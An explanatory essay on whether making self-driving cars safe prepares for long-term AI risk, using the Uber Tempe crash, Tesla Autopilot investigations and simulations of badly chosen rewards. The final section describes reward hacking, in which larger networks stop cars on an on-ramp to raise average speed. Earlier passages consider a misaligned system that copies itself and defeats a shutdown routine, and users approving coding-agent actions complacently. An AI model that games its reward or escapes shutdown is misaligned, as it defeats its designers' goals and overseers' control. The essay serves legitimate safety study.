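# Self-driving cars and other near-term AI as preparation for long-term AI risk

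## The argument and the background it needs

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving at least some of the time. Most people who build these cars want to sell rides or reduce road deaths. Since about 2015, some researchers have argued that the work is also worth doing because making self-driving cars safe is practice for making far more capable future AI safe. Critics reply that the lessons may not carry over, and that people who wrongly believe they do could trust a powerful system when they shouldn't.

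The argument is about long-term AI risk, the risk that AI much more capable than today's causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, including loss of human control. Writers on this risk usually have in mind general AI, which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, rather than narrow AI, which does one bounded task such as driving. The distinction is not clear-cut. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, disputes the view that only narrow AI can drive a car and suggests that general AI might cope better with rare situations.

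"Near-term" and "long-term" are also ambiguous. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers use them for four different things: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Capability is the one that matters for the argument about preparation, because the dispute is over whether what engineers learn from a system that can only drive still holds for a system that can do much more.

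### How a self-driving car works

Most self-driving cars divide the work of driving into stages. In the first, perception, software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". In the prediction stage, the software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. In the planning stage, it selects a path and speed for the car that keep clear of the predicted paths, obey traffic law and still make progress. A controller then converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

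When a child is standing half-hidden behind a parked van and perception labels the child as a pedestrian, prediction assigns some probability to a step into the road, and the planner slows the car. If perception instead labels the child as a bin, prediction assigns no movement to it and the planner won't slow the car for it, even though both later stages are working as intended. Some newer designs use one large neural network trained to go straight from sensor readings to a path. This removes the boundaries between the stages, but it also makes it harder for engineers to tell where a mistake began.

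According to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), such a system is difficult to test because it combines many modules and has to handle a very wide range of situations in open surroundings. Testers cannot list all of these situations in advance.

Developers narrow the problem by choosing an operating domain ("operational design domain" in standards documents), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they design the system to work. A taxi service might run only in certain districts of one city and suspend trips in heavy snow.

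Developers also use remote assistance, in which off-site staff respond to a driverless car's requests for guidance but do not steer it. If a fire engine blocks a street, for example, the car stops and sends a request with camera images to an operations centre. A staff member confirms that the car may use the oncoming lane, and the software then plans and drives the manoeuvre.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation by how the software and the human divide the work.

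| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and stays responsible |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | May look away, but must take over on request |
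| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A car counts as self-driving from Level 3 upwards, and as driverless when nobody in it is responsible for driving, which Levels 4 and 5 allow. The levels do not measure how well a system drives. A Level 2 system may handle a motorway for hours without a mistake, but it is still Level 2 because its maker requires the driver to watch the road.

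### Distribution shift and alignment

Two more terms come from AI research, and a piece of logic makes both easier to understand. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) present it in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that first came out in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They explain that a proof that a system is safe has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ stands for assumptions about the environment and ψ for requirements on the system's behaviour. Even if the proof is flawless, the system can cause harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require.

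Suppose engineers prove that a car will stay between the lane markings (ψ) as long as the markings are visible (φ). If snow covers the markings, φ is false and the proof no longer guarantees ψ. If the markings are visible but lead into a trench that a road crew dug that morning, the car can satisfy ψ and still drive into the trench.

The snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave another example in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms performs very well on similar speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. He wanted a system that could detect when an input was unlike its training data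 and respond with caution.

The trench is an example of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. The engineers intended a safe journey but wrote down something else. As Russell and colleagues point out, no proof can show that ψ matches what was intended, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. Systems that learn from a score can have a related problem called reward hacking, in which the software scores well without achieving what the score is meant to represent.

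### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Limited AI systems already show small versions of the problems that researchers expect in more capable ones.
2. Solving those problems in real use yields techniques, methods of proving a system safe, trained people and institutions.
3. These will still help when AI is far more capable.
4. Therefore, making today's limited systems safe is useful preparation for long-term AI risk.

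Amodei is the clearest source for the first premise. He and several colleagues had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five ways machine-learning systems go wrong, mostly using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. In Conn's transcript, he tells Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, that he found the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking. But he wanted researchers to stick for the time being to systems that existed or that companies would build within a few years. He suggested that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to the kind of scenario Bostrom describes.

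Amodei's reason for studying existing systems was tactical. A researcher who suspects a fault in an existing system can test for it, find that only part of it is present, and try again, which is impossible with a system that does not exist. This argument about method is sound. His argument that current problems resemble later ones is weaker, but he did not overstate it. He said he hoped that current problems would shed light on later ones, and he stressed how limited the systems of 2016 were.

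A year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), McAllister and colleagues adapted its title for *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) cites both papers.

A stronger form of the first premise is that self-driving cars and AI doctors cannot become practical until engineers have solved limited versions of AI safety. The argument is that cars meet unfamiliar objects even on ordinary streets. A car would be useless if it braked for all of them and dangerous if it ignored them, so engineers have to make it reliable in situations they didn't foresee. Sceptics answer that a car has clear goals, and that failing to recognise an object in the snow has little to do with human values.

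Handling the unexpected is a real safety problem, but it is closer to distribution shift than to alignment. The bolder claim also leaves open whether the limited solutions would scale up. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has made a separate claim, that working self-driving cars would be a warning sign of general AI.

### What the work is supposed to yield

Russell and colleagues make a precise and fairly narrow claim about techniques, which is that automated vehicles are a "test-bed" for ways of handing control between a machine and a person. Some safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons, should stay under meaningful human control, so someone has to work out how control passes back and forth. They expected this work to inform wider research on how teams of humans and computers should divide tasks, including when to call on human judgement and for which decisions. Their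 long-term agenda also takes up verification, a theme of the short-term one, on the grounds that proofs about components and whole systems will become more valuable as AI grows more powerful. It adds a problem that cars do not present, which is how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself.

Stephen Casper makes a stronger claim in a forum post that is the fullest statement of the argument. He was replying to a December 2022 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that companies might use alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that annoyed users might then turn against alignment itself. Casper accepted the warning but rejected any suggestion that work on catastrophic risk is separate from present applications. He argued that for self-driving cars to go well, engineers would need to develop and repeatedly improve techniques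 for robustness, reliability, and detecting and handling anomalies. He found it incredibly hard to imagine self-driving cars succeeding without tools and governance strategies that people could later adapt for higher stakes. This argument relies on what one can imagine, and the post gives no example of such a transfer.

Work on self-driving cars can also produce methods for proving safety, which are separate from safety itself, since a company may have a safe car and be unable to show that it is safe. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* favours an approach that relies on data and does not require safety specialists to study the AI's internal design. The survey describes this approach as long-term and transferable because it does not depend on a particular architecture. If that is right, the approach could outlast the present generation of cars. But the survey also calls for every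 vehicle in a fleet to behave consistently, and opposes letting each car keep learning from its own use. This consistency allows evidence from one car to count as evidence about the others, a large advantage that other kinds of system may not offer.

Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar (2015) made an early case for institutions in *Self-driving cars*, a short piece on British policy that described driverless cars as a chance to build a legal framework for later automation. They asked who is liable when a system fails, how the law can give everyone an interest in preventing failure, and how engineers can protect systems against remote sabotage and unknown errors in their code. They expected society to get some of the answers wrong at first, and they wanted to start soon because, if more dramatic automation is coming, a mistake made early with cars would do less harm than the same mistake made later.

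Liability for self-driving cars is an awkward question. Russell and colleagues write that if the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads each year, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than the 20,000 letters of thanks they had earned.

Aviation suggests what a mature safety institution can do. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents, mostly in aviation. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes part of the dramatic improvement in air safety to the lessons the board learns from each crash. Whether a similar body could do the same for AI depends on whether it has accidents to study and whether we survive them.

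Even friendly readers did not treat the institutional case as urgent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the pair posted their piece as *Long-term reasons to favour self-driving cars*, someone asked how ordinary individuals could help. One commenter guessed that the idea justified staying open to good opportunities, but not putting much work into finding them.

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) asked whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding and talent. She found little competition for funding or talent, because donors who cared about advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on current systems, and the two fields tended to attract different people. She did find competition for media attention, and would happily have given all of it to present-day concerns.

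Her account of money and staff describes a field that was still very small, and it is now more dated than her technical point that some problems matter both now and later. She named two such problems, interpretability (the effort to understand what goes on inside a model) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err). She wanted more people to work on such problems in current systems "while keeping scalability to more advanced future systems in mind". That condition excludes a fix that works only because a car has four wheels and a brake pedal.

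Some specialists believe that driving has already delivered. Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, draws lessons for AI in general in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The slides of a talk by Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, list five lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker":

- human errors in operation give way to human errors in coding;
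- failure modes can be surprising;
- estimates of probability do not approximate judgement under uncertainty;
- maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it;
- those who introduce AI should understand its effects on the wider system.

These five points are warnings, which carry over to other AI systems more easily than tools do. An engineer at any AI company could accept all five and still have to find out how her own system fails.

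### The condition on the argument

Nothing above proves the third premise. The most careful treatment of it is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* by Critch and Krueger (2020), who take long-term risk very seriously. They separate ordinary safety from existential safety, which they define as preventing human extinction. In their view, the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten humanity as a whole, though a self-driving car could certainly kill individuals. Solutions to the car's problems could improve existential safety if they generalise well to more powerful systems. If they work on today's systems but fail on those, they could create a false sense of security and cause existential problems later.

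This condition matters because, as Critch and Krueger describe, safety work on cars could increase long-term risk if people rely on a technique outside the range in which it works. They conclude that asking which techniques will generalise is an important research subject in its own right.

Critch and Krueger apply the condition to the handover of control, the same problem for which Russell and colleagues had recommended cars. Switching off a car at speed is not a safe way to stop it, so they treat a good shutdown as a handoff that leaves a human controller able to proceed safely. Even if engineers learn to pass control from one car to one driver, allowing for the driver's reaction time, the same principles might fail for an automated air traffic control system, where several human controllers would have to take over at once and coordinate. Similarly, a plain "stop and power down" routine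 might work for many simple systems but fail against a powerful misaligned one that had already copied itself. They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that trouble follows when a person and a machine work on very different time scales.

Critch still takes work on cars seriously. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reproduces part of an interview in which he complains of hearing, many times, that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". He asks what would count as AI safety if preventing crashes by AI-driven cars does not. He objects to using the phrase "AI safety" for two different goals. Work on cars is safety work, but how much of it bears on extinction is an open question that has to be settled separately for each technique.

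### Other applications, and how to judge a case

Other kinds of AI could also fill this role. Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar expect much more automation in medical diagnosis, and medical AI would raise the problem of alignment more sharply than a car does, since patients differ in what they want from treatment. Russell and colleagues mention autonomous trading systems, along with vehicles, as a source of demand for strong guarantees. A trading program can act within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Casper adds recommender systems, the software that selects what a user sees next on a video or social media service. Making them go well would mean inferring what people truly want rather than what they seem to want, which is already a form of alignment. He also lists AI weapons, which would require new national and international law, and text and image generators,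 whose misuse would require legal definitions of harm and ways to seek redress.

People would not learn the same things from all of these applications, or learn them equally well, partly because some failures are easier to investigate than others. A car crash has a time, a place and usually a police report, while a recommender system that slowly worsens its users' judgement leaves investigators nothing so definite to examine. A lesson that depends on one system's features may not apply to a system that lacks them.

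Three questions therefore apply to any episode from driving that someone offers as preparation for general AI:

1. What did engineers, companies or regulators learn?
2. Which feature of driving made it possible to learn it?
3. Does general AI share that feature?

Handover shows why the second question is needed. Researchers can measure how long a driver takes to regain control because the task is narrow, the driver knows how to do it, and the trial can be repeated on the same stretch of road with another driver. But a person taking over from a general system may not understand the task, and there may be no chance to repeat the trial.

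## Uber's 2018 crash and Tesla's Autopilot: people set to supervise a machine

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. An employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a detailed record of the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore covers both what the software detected and predicted at each moment and where the operator was looking.

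### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own lidar, radars and cameras. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
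|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
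| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's previously tracked positions. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

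Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her successive positions would have shown that she was heading into the car's path. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its label for her. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software treated her as moving with the traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

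The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began.

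After the wait, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

Losing track of Herzberg's movement probably did more harm than the wait. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the limits Uber had set, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, by a rough calculation. That could have improved her chances of surviving. The software would have had to act earlier to miss her altogether within those limits.

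The Volvo also had a factory system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

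Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. Over the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

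Even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg when the radar detected her, because the car was still leaving a curve. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### What Uber knew

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

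The operator comes first in that list, but most of the report's findings concern the company. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber thought a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change let Uber run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

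After Uber removed the second person from its cars, no one else was there to see what the operator was doing. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

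Uber had also trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said that they met jaywalkers on the road as well. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. This makes the crash hard to excuse as a rare event that nobody could have foreseen.

### When an object fits no category

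People who debate AI risk have disagreed about whether the software failed to recognise Herzberg or failed to decide what to do about an object it could not recognise. This matters for the argument about preparation because, if the software only failed to recognise her, better sensors and more training data might fix the problem, and the crash would offer few lessons for other kinds of AI.

Those who call the crash a recognition failure point out that correct recognition would have prevented it. They add that a car only needs to notice something solid moving into its lane, which takes no advanced safety concepts. Their opponents reply that a safe car must stay safe even when it misidentifies something.

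The opponents also think "don't crash into things" is harder than it sounds, because the software has to predict where an object is going even if its label changes or is wrong.

The NTSB's timeline mostly supports the second view. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the car tracked her until it hit her. The software's label for her kept changing, and Uber had designed it to discard useful information each time. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, also criticizes the design for leaving no room for a rule to avoid any object on a collision course.

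*Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), a blog post by a Google employee, adds more tentatively that the software seems to have picked the most likely category and path for each object and then acted as if they were certain. A car built that way would ignore a 49% chance that a pedestrian was about to step in front of it. The post argues that a system with so many false alarms that it must wait a second before reacting isn't ready for public roads.

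After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. It also removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence, because Uber tested its repairs on the accident that had prompted them. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

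Amodei's principle of caution with unfamiliar inputs applies to any AI system. Uber's software violated it by treating unknown objects as stationary.

Uber's repairs are harder to apply to other AI systems than the principle is. Sensors can measure the position and speed of any object on a road without identifying it, and slowing down is usually a reasonable response. An AI system that meets an unfamiliar contract or computer network has no such simple measurements to use. It may be able to stop and ask someone, but then its safety depends on that person's attention.

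### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The research also shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain, unless the machine improves so much that it no longer needs one.

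The Tempe operator chose to watch television, which could be seen as different from slowly losing concentration. The NTSB accepts that the distraction was deliberate but also calls it a typical effect of complacency. Both can be true, because a person is more likely to take that risk in a car that seems to manage without her, and she had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Another 17 or 18 operators were also caught with phones, which makes it difficult to treat her as unusually careless.

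About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She could respond to a warning, but in the emergency Uber relied on her to notice the danger without one, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Trials that time a driver's response to an alarm say little about whether a bored driver will notice that there should have been one.

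### Autopilot and the ordinary driver

Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training and were paid to stay attentive. Tesla's Autopilot gives a similar task to ordinary drivers. It combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. This is Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road throughout. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of crashes involving Level 2 systems in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

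The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and acts on defects, then carried out a much larger investigation. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

NHTSA set aside 377 of the 956 crashes, although people sometimes quote the total as though Autopilot caused them all. It excluded crashes where the evidence was indeterminate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to Autopilot. The most serious group was the 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people.

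For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

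These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. So Tesla's monitoring had accepted people as attentive who, on NHTSA's evidence, were not.

In a further 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have turned off Autosteer by accident, usually by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then kept its speed but no longer steered to stay in its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering. Supervisors can fail because they don't know which parts of the job the machine is still doing, as well as because they aren't paying attention.

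NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot was permissive and did little to keep the driver engaged. It also resisted manual steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. Other systems paused lane-keeping when the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, making it easier for the driver to stay involved. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

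NHTSA's investigation found that many serious crashes followed a foreseeable failure by drivers to supervise Autopilot, and that Tesla's safeguards against this failure were too weak. It did not show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla did not learn of every crash, and NHTSA said that gaps in the company's data left the true crash rate uncertain. Drivers without Autopilot also fail to brake for things they should have seen.

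### A recall and a jury

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot, to be fixed by a software update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes larger alerts, placed closer to the driver's line of sight in the Model 3 and Model Y. With some exceptions, drivers would lose Autopilot for a week if the system detected them not paying attention three times. The recall text quoted by Teslarati also covers using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls.

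In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and, on the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and says that owners had to opt in to part of the repair, which drivers could easily reverse. PropertyCasualty360 reported that NHTSA's tests found no difference in when the sequence of driver warnings began before and after the update.

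The update may have had some effect despite those 20 crashes. NHTSA had found 216 crashes of the same three main types in the year to August 2023, so 20 in about four months could be an improvement. But the agency gave no mileage for the updated cars, and the later list may have been incomplete.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road.

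Courts have also considered how much blame belongs to a negligent supervisor and how much to the company that relied on one. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at 62 mph in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports about $43 million in compensatory damages and another $200 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame and that carmakers are not liable for the harm reckless drivers cause.

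The case was still on appeal in late 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

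Tesla has settled other Autopilot cases before trial, at least four of them between the verdict and the February ruling. NHTSA has upgraded a separate inquiry into how Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software performs in poor visibility. That software also requires a driver to supervise it.

The verdict may be overturned on appeal, and one jury does not settle the law. Still, it gives companies a reason to design for inattentive drivers. A warning in the manual may not be enough if the company knows many people will ignore it.

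### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps on its own. A coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It may ask for approval before running a command that could do damage, and some products let users turn these requests off. A programmer who leaves them on has a job similar to the Tempe operator's, because nearly every proposed action is fine and the programmer has to notice the one that isn't.

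Research on complacency suggests that users will read requests less carefully as agents become more reliable. Cars give us good reason to expect this, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is for agents. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that users are careless, because if 98 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 98. We need to measure how often people approve the other two. NHTSA could examine video to see when a hazard came into view. With agents, researchers could insert harmful commands into a test and count how many people stop them.

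The comparison is partly reassuring, because an AI agent can usually wait for a person's answer, whereas a car at 44 mph cannot. A reviewer with ten minutes to think is in a much better position than a driver with two seconds. Remote assistance for driverless cars is closer to the reviewer's situation, because the car stops while it waits for a person's help.

In another respect, supervising an agent is harder than supervising a car. An attentive driver can see a lorry across the road and knows that hitting it would be bad, but an attentive programmer may read every word of a command and still not understand what it will do to a system with thousands of files. Restoring attention therefore solves most of the problem for the driver but may solve very little of it for the programmer.

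The remedies from driving therefore differ in how much they offer.

| Remedy in cars | Evidence that it worked | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an independent braking system on | Good for this crash: Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track tests | Separate controls that block dangerous actions even if the user approves them |
| Restore the second operator | NTSB judged it a useful extra layer; no measured effect on crashes | A second reviewer, though two people can make the same mistake |
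| Monitor the operator's gaze and report lapses | NTSB judged it a start; no measured effect on crashes | Checks on whether reviewers catch planted errors |
| Make warnings larger and suspend inattentive drivers | Unproven: NHTSA questioned Tesla's recall | Clearer requests, and loss of automatic approval after careless use |
| Restrict speed and routes | Uber reported no extra false alarms at 25 mph | Limits on the files, accounts and networks an agent can reach |

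Developers of agents should prioritize the first and last of these, because neither relies on a person staying alert. More approval requests could make matters worse if users learn to approve them without reading.

Engineers can define a collision in advance and build a separate system, like Volvo's, to prevent it. They can also build separate systems to block some of an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or sending money. But they cannot list every harmful thing a general system might do, so a person would still have to judge whatever falls outside the list.

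## Simulated traffic and badly chosen rewards

Engineers can define a collision exactly, but good driving is much harder to define. Software that learns to drive by trial and error needs good driving expressed as a numerical score. Several research groups have used driving to study what happens when the score is badly chosen, a problem that can affect any AI system that learns from one.

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. The outcome people want is often hard to measure, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. In reward hacking, the software scores well on the proxy without producing the outcome people want.

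Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting to join from an on-ramp. The city wants short journeys but rewards the software for average speed. If the tenth car merges, the others make room and all ten travel at 50 mph. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine travel at 60 mph and the average is (9 × 60 + 0) ÷ 10 = 54 mph. The software therefore scores higher by leaving the tenth car on the ramp for ever, even though this saves each of the other drivers only two minutes on a ten-mile journey. With four cars on the motorway instead of nine, leaving the fifth on the ramp would give an average of only 48 mph, so merging would score higher, and a designer who tested the reward only in light traffic would miss the problem.

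### Cars that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt produced this behaviour in a traffic simulator. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they could and slowing down when they got too close to the car in front. A neural network controlled the acceleration of the rest, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes but deliberately rewarded the network for high average speed.

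Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. The average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

The team tested nine flawed proxies in four simulations, which covered traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with Type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. For each proxy, the team trained networks of different sizes and scored them on a "true" reward that represented the real goal.

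| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
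| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt changes phase transitions. Each one appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, rather than in a single car's driving over time. The danger is that a developer will see a small model behave well in tests and assume that a larger one will too.

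Calling a reward "true" involves some judgement. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and they count as failures only because the researchers judged them from the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. The larger COVID network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but the researchers scored it lower because early restrictions might cause unrest. The on-ramp result is easier to accept, since nobody would defend leaving people on the on-ramp indefinitely.

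Choosing a proxy that usually rises and falls with the real goal does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues found reward hacking, the proxy already had this property. The exception was average speed at the on-ramp, which tended to rise when the true reward fell. A careful designer would therefore be most likely to catch this example, which is also the most vivid in the paper.

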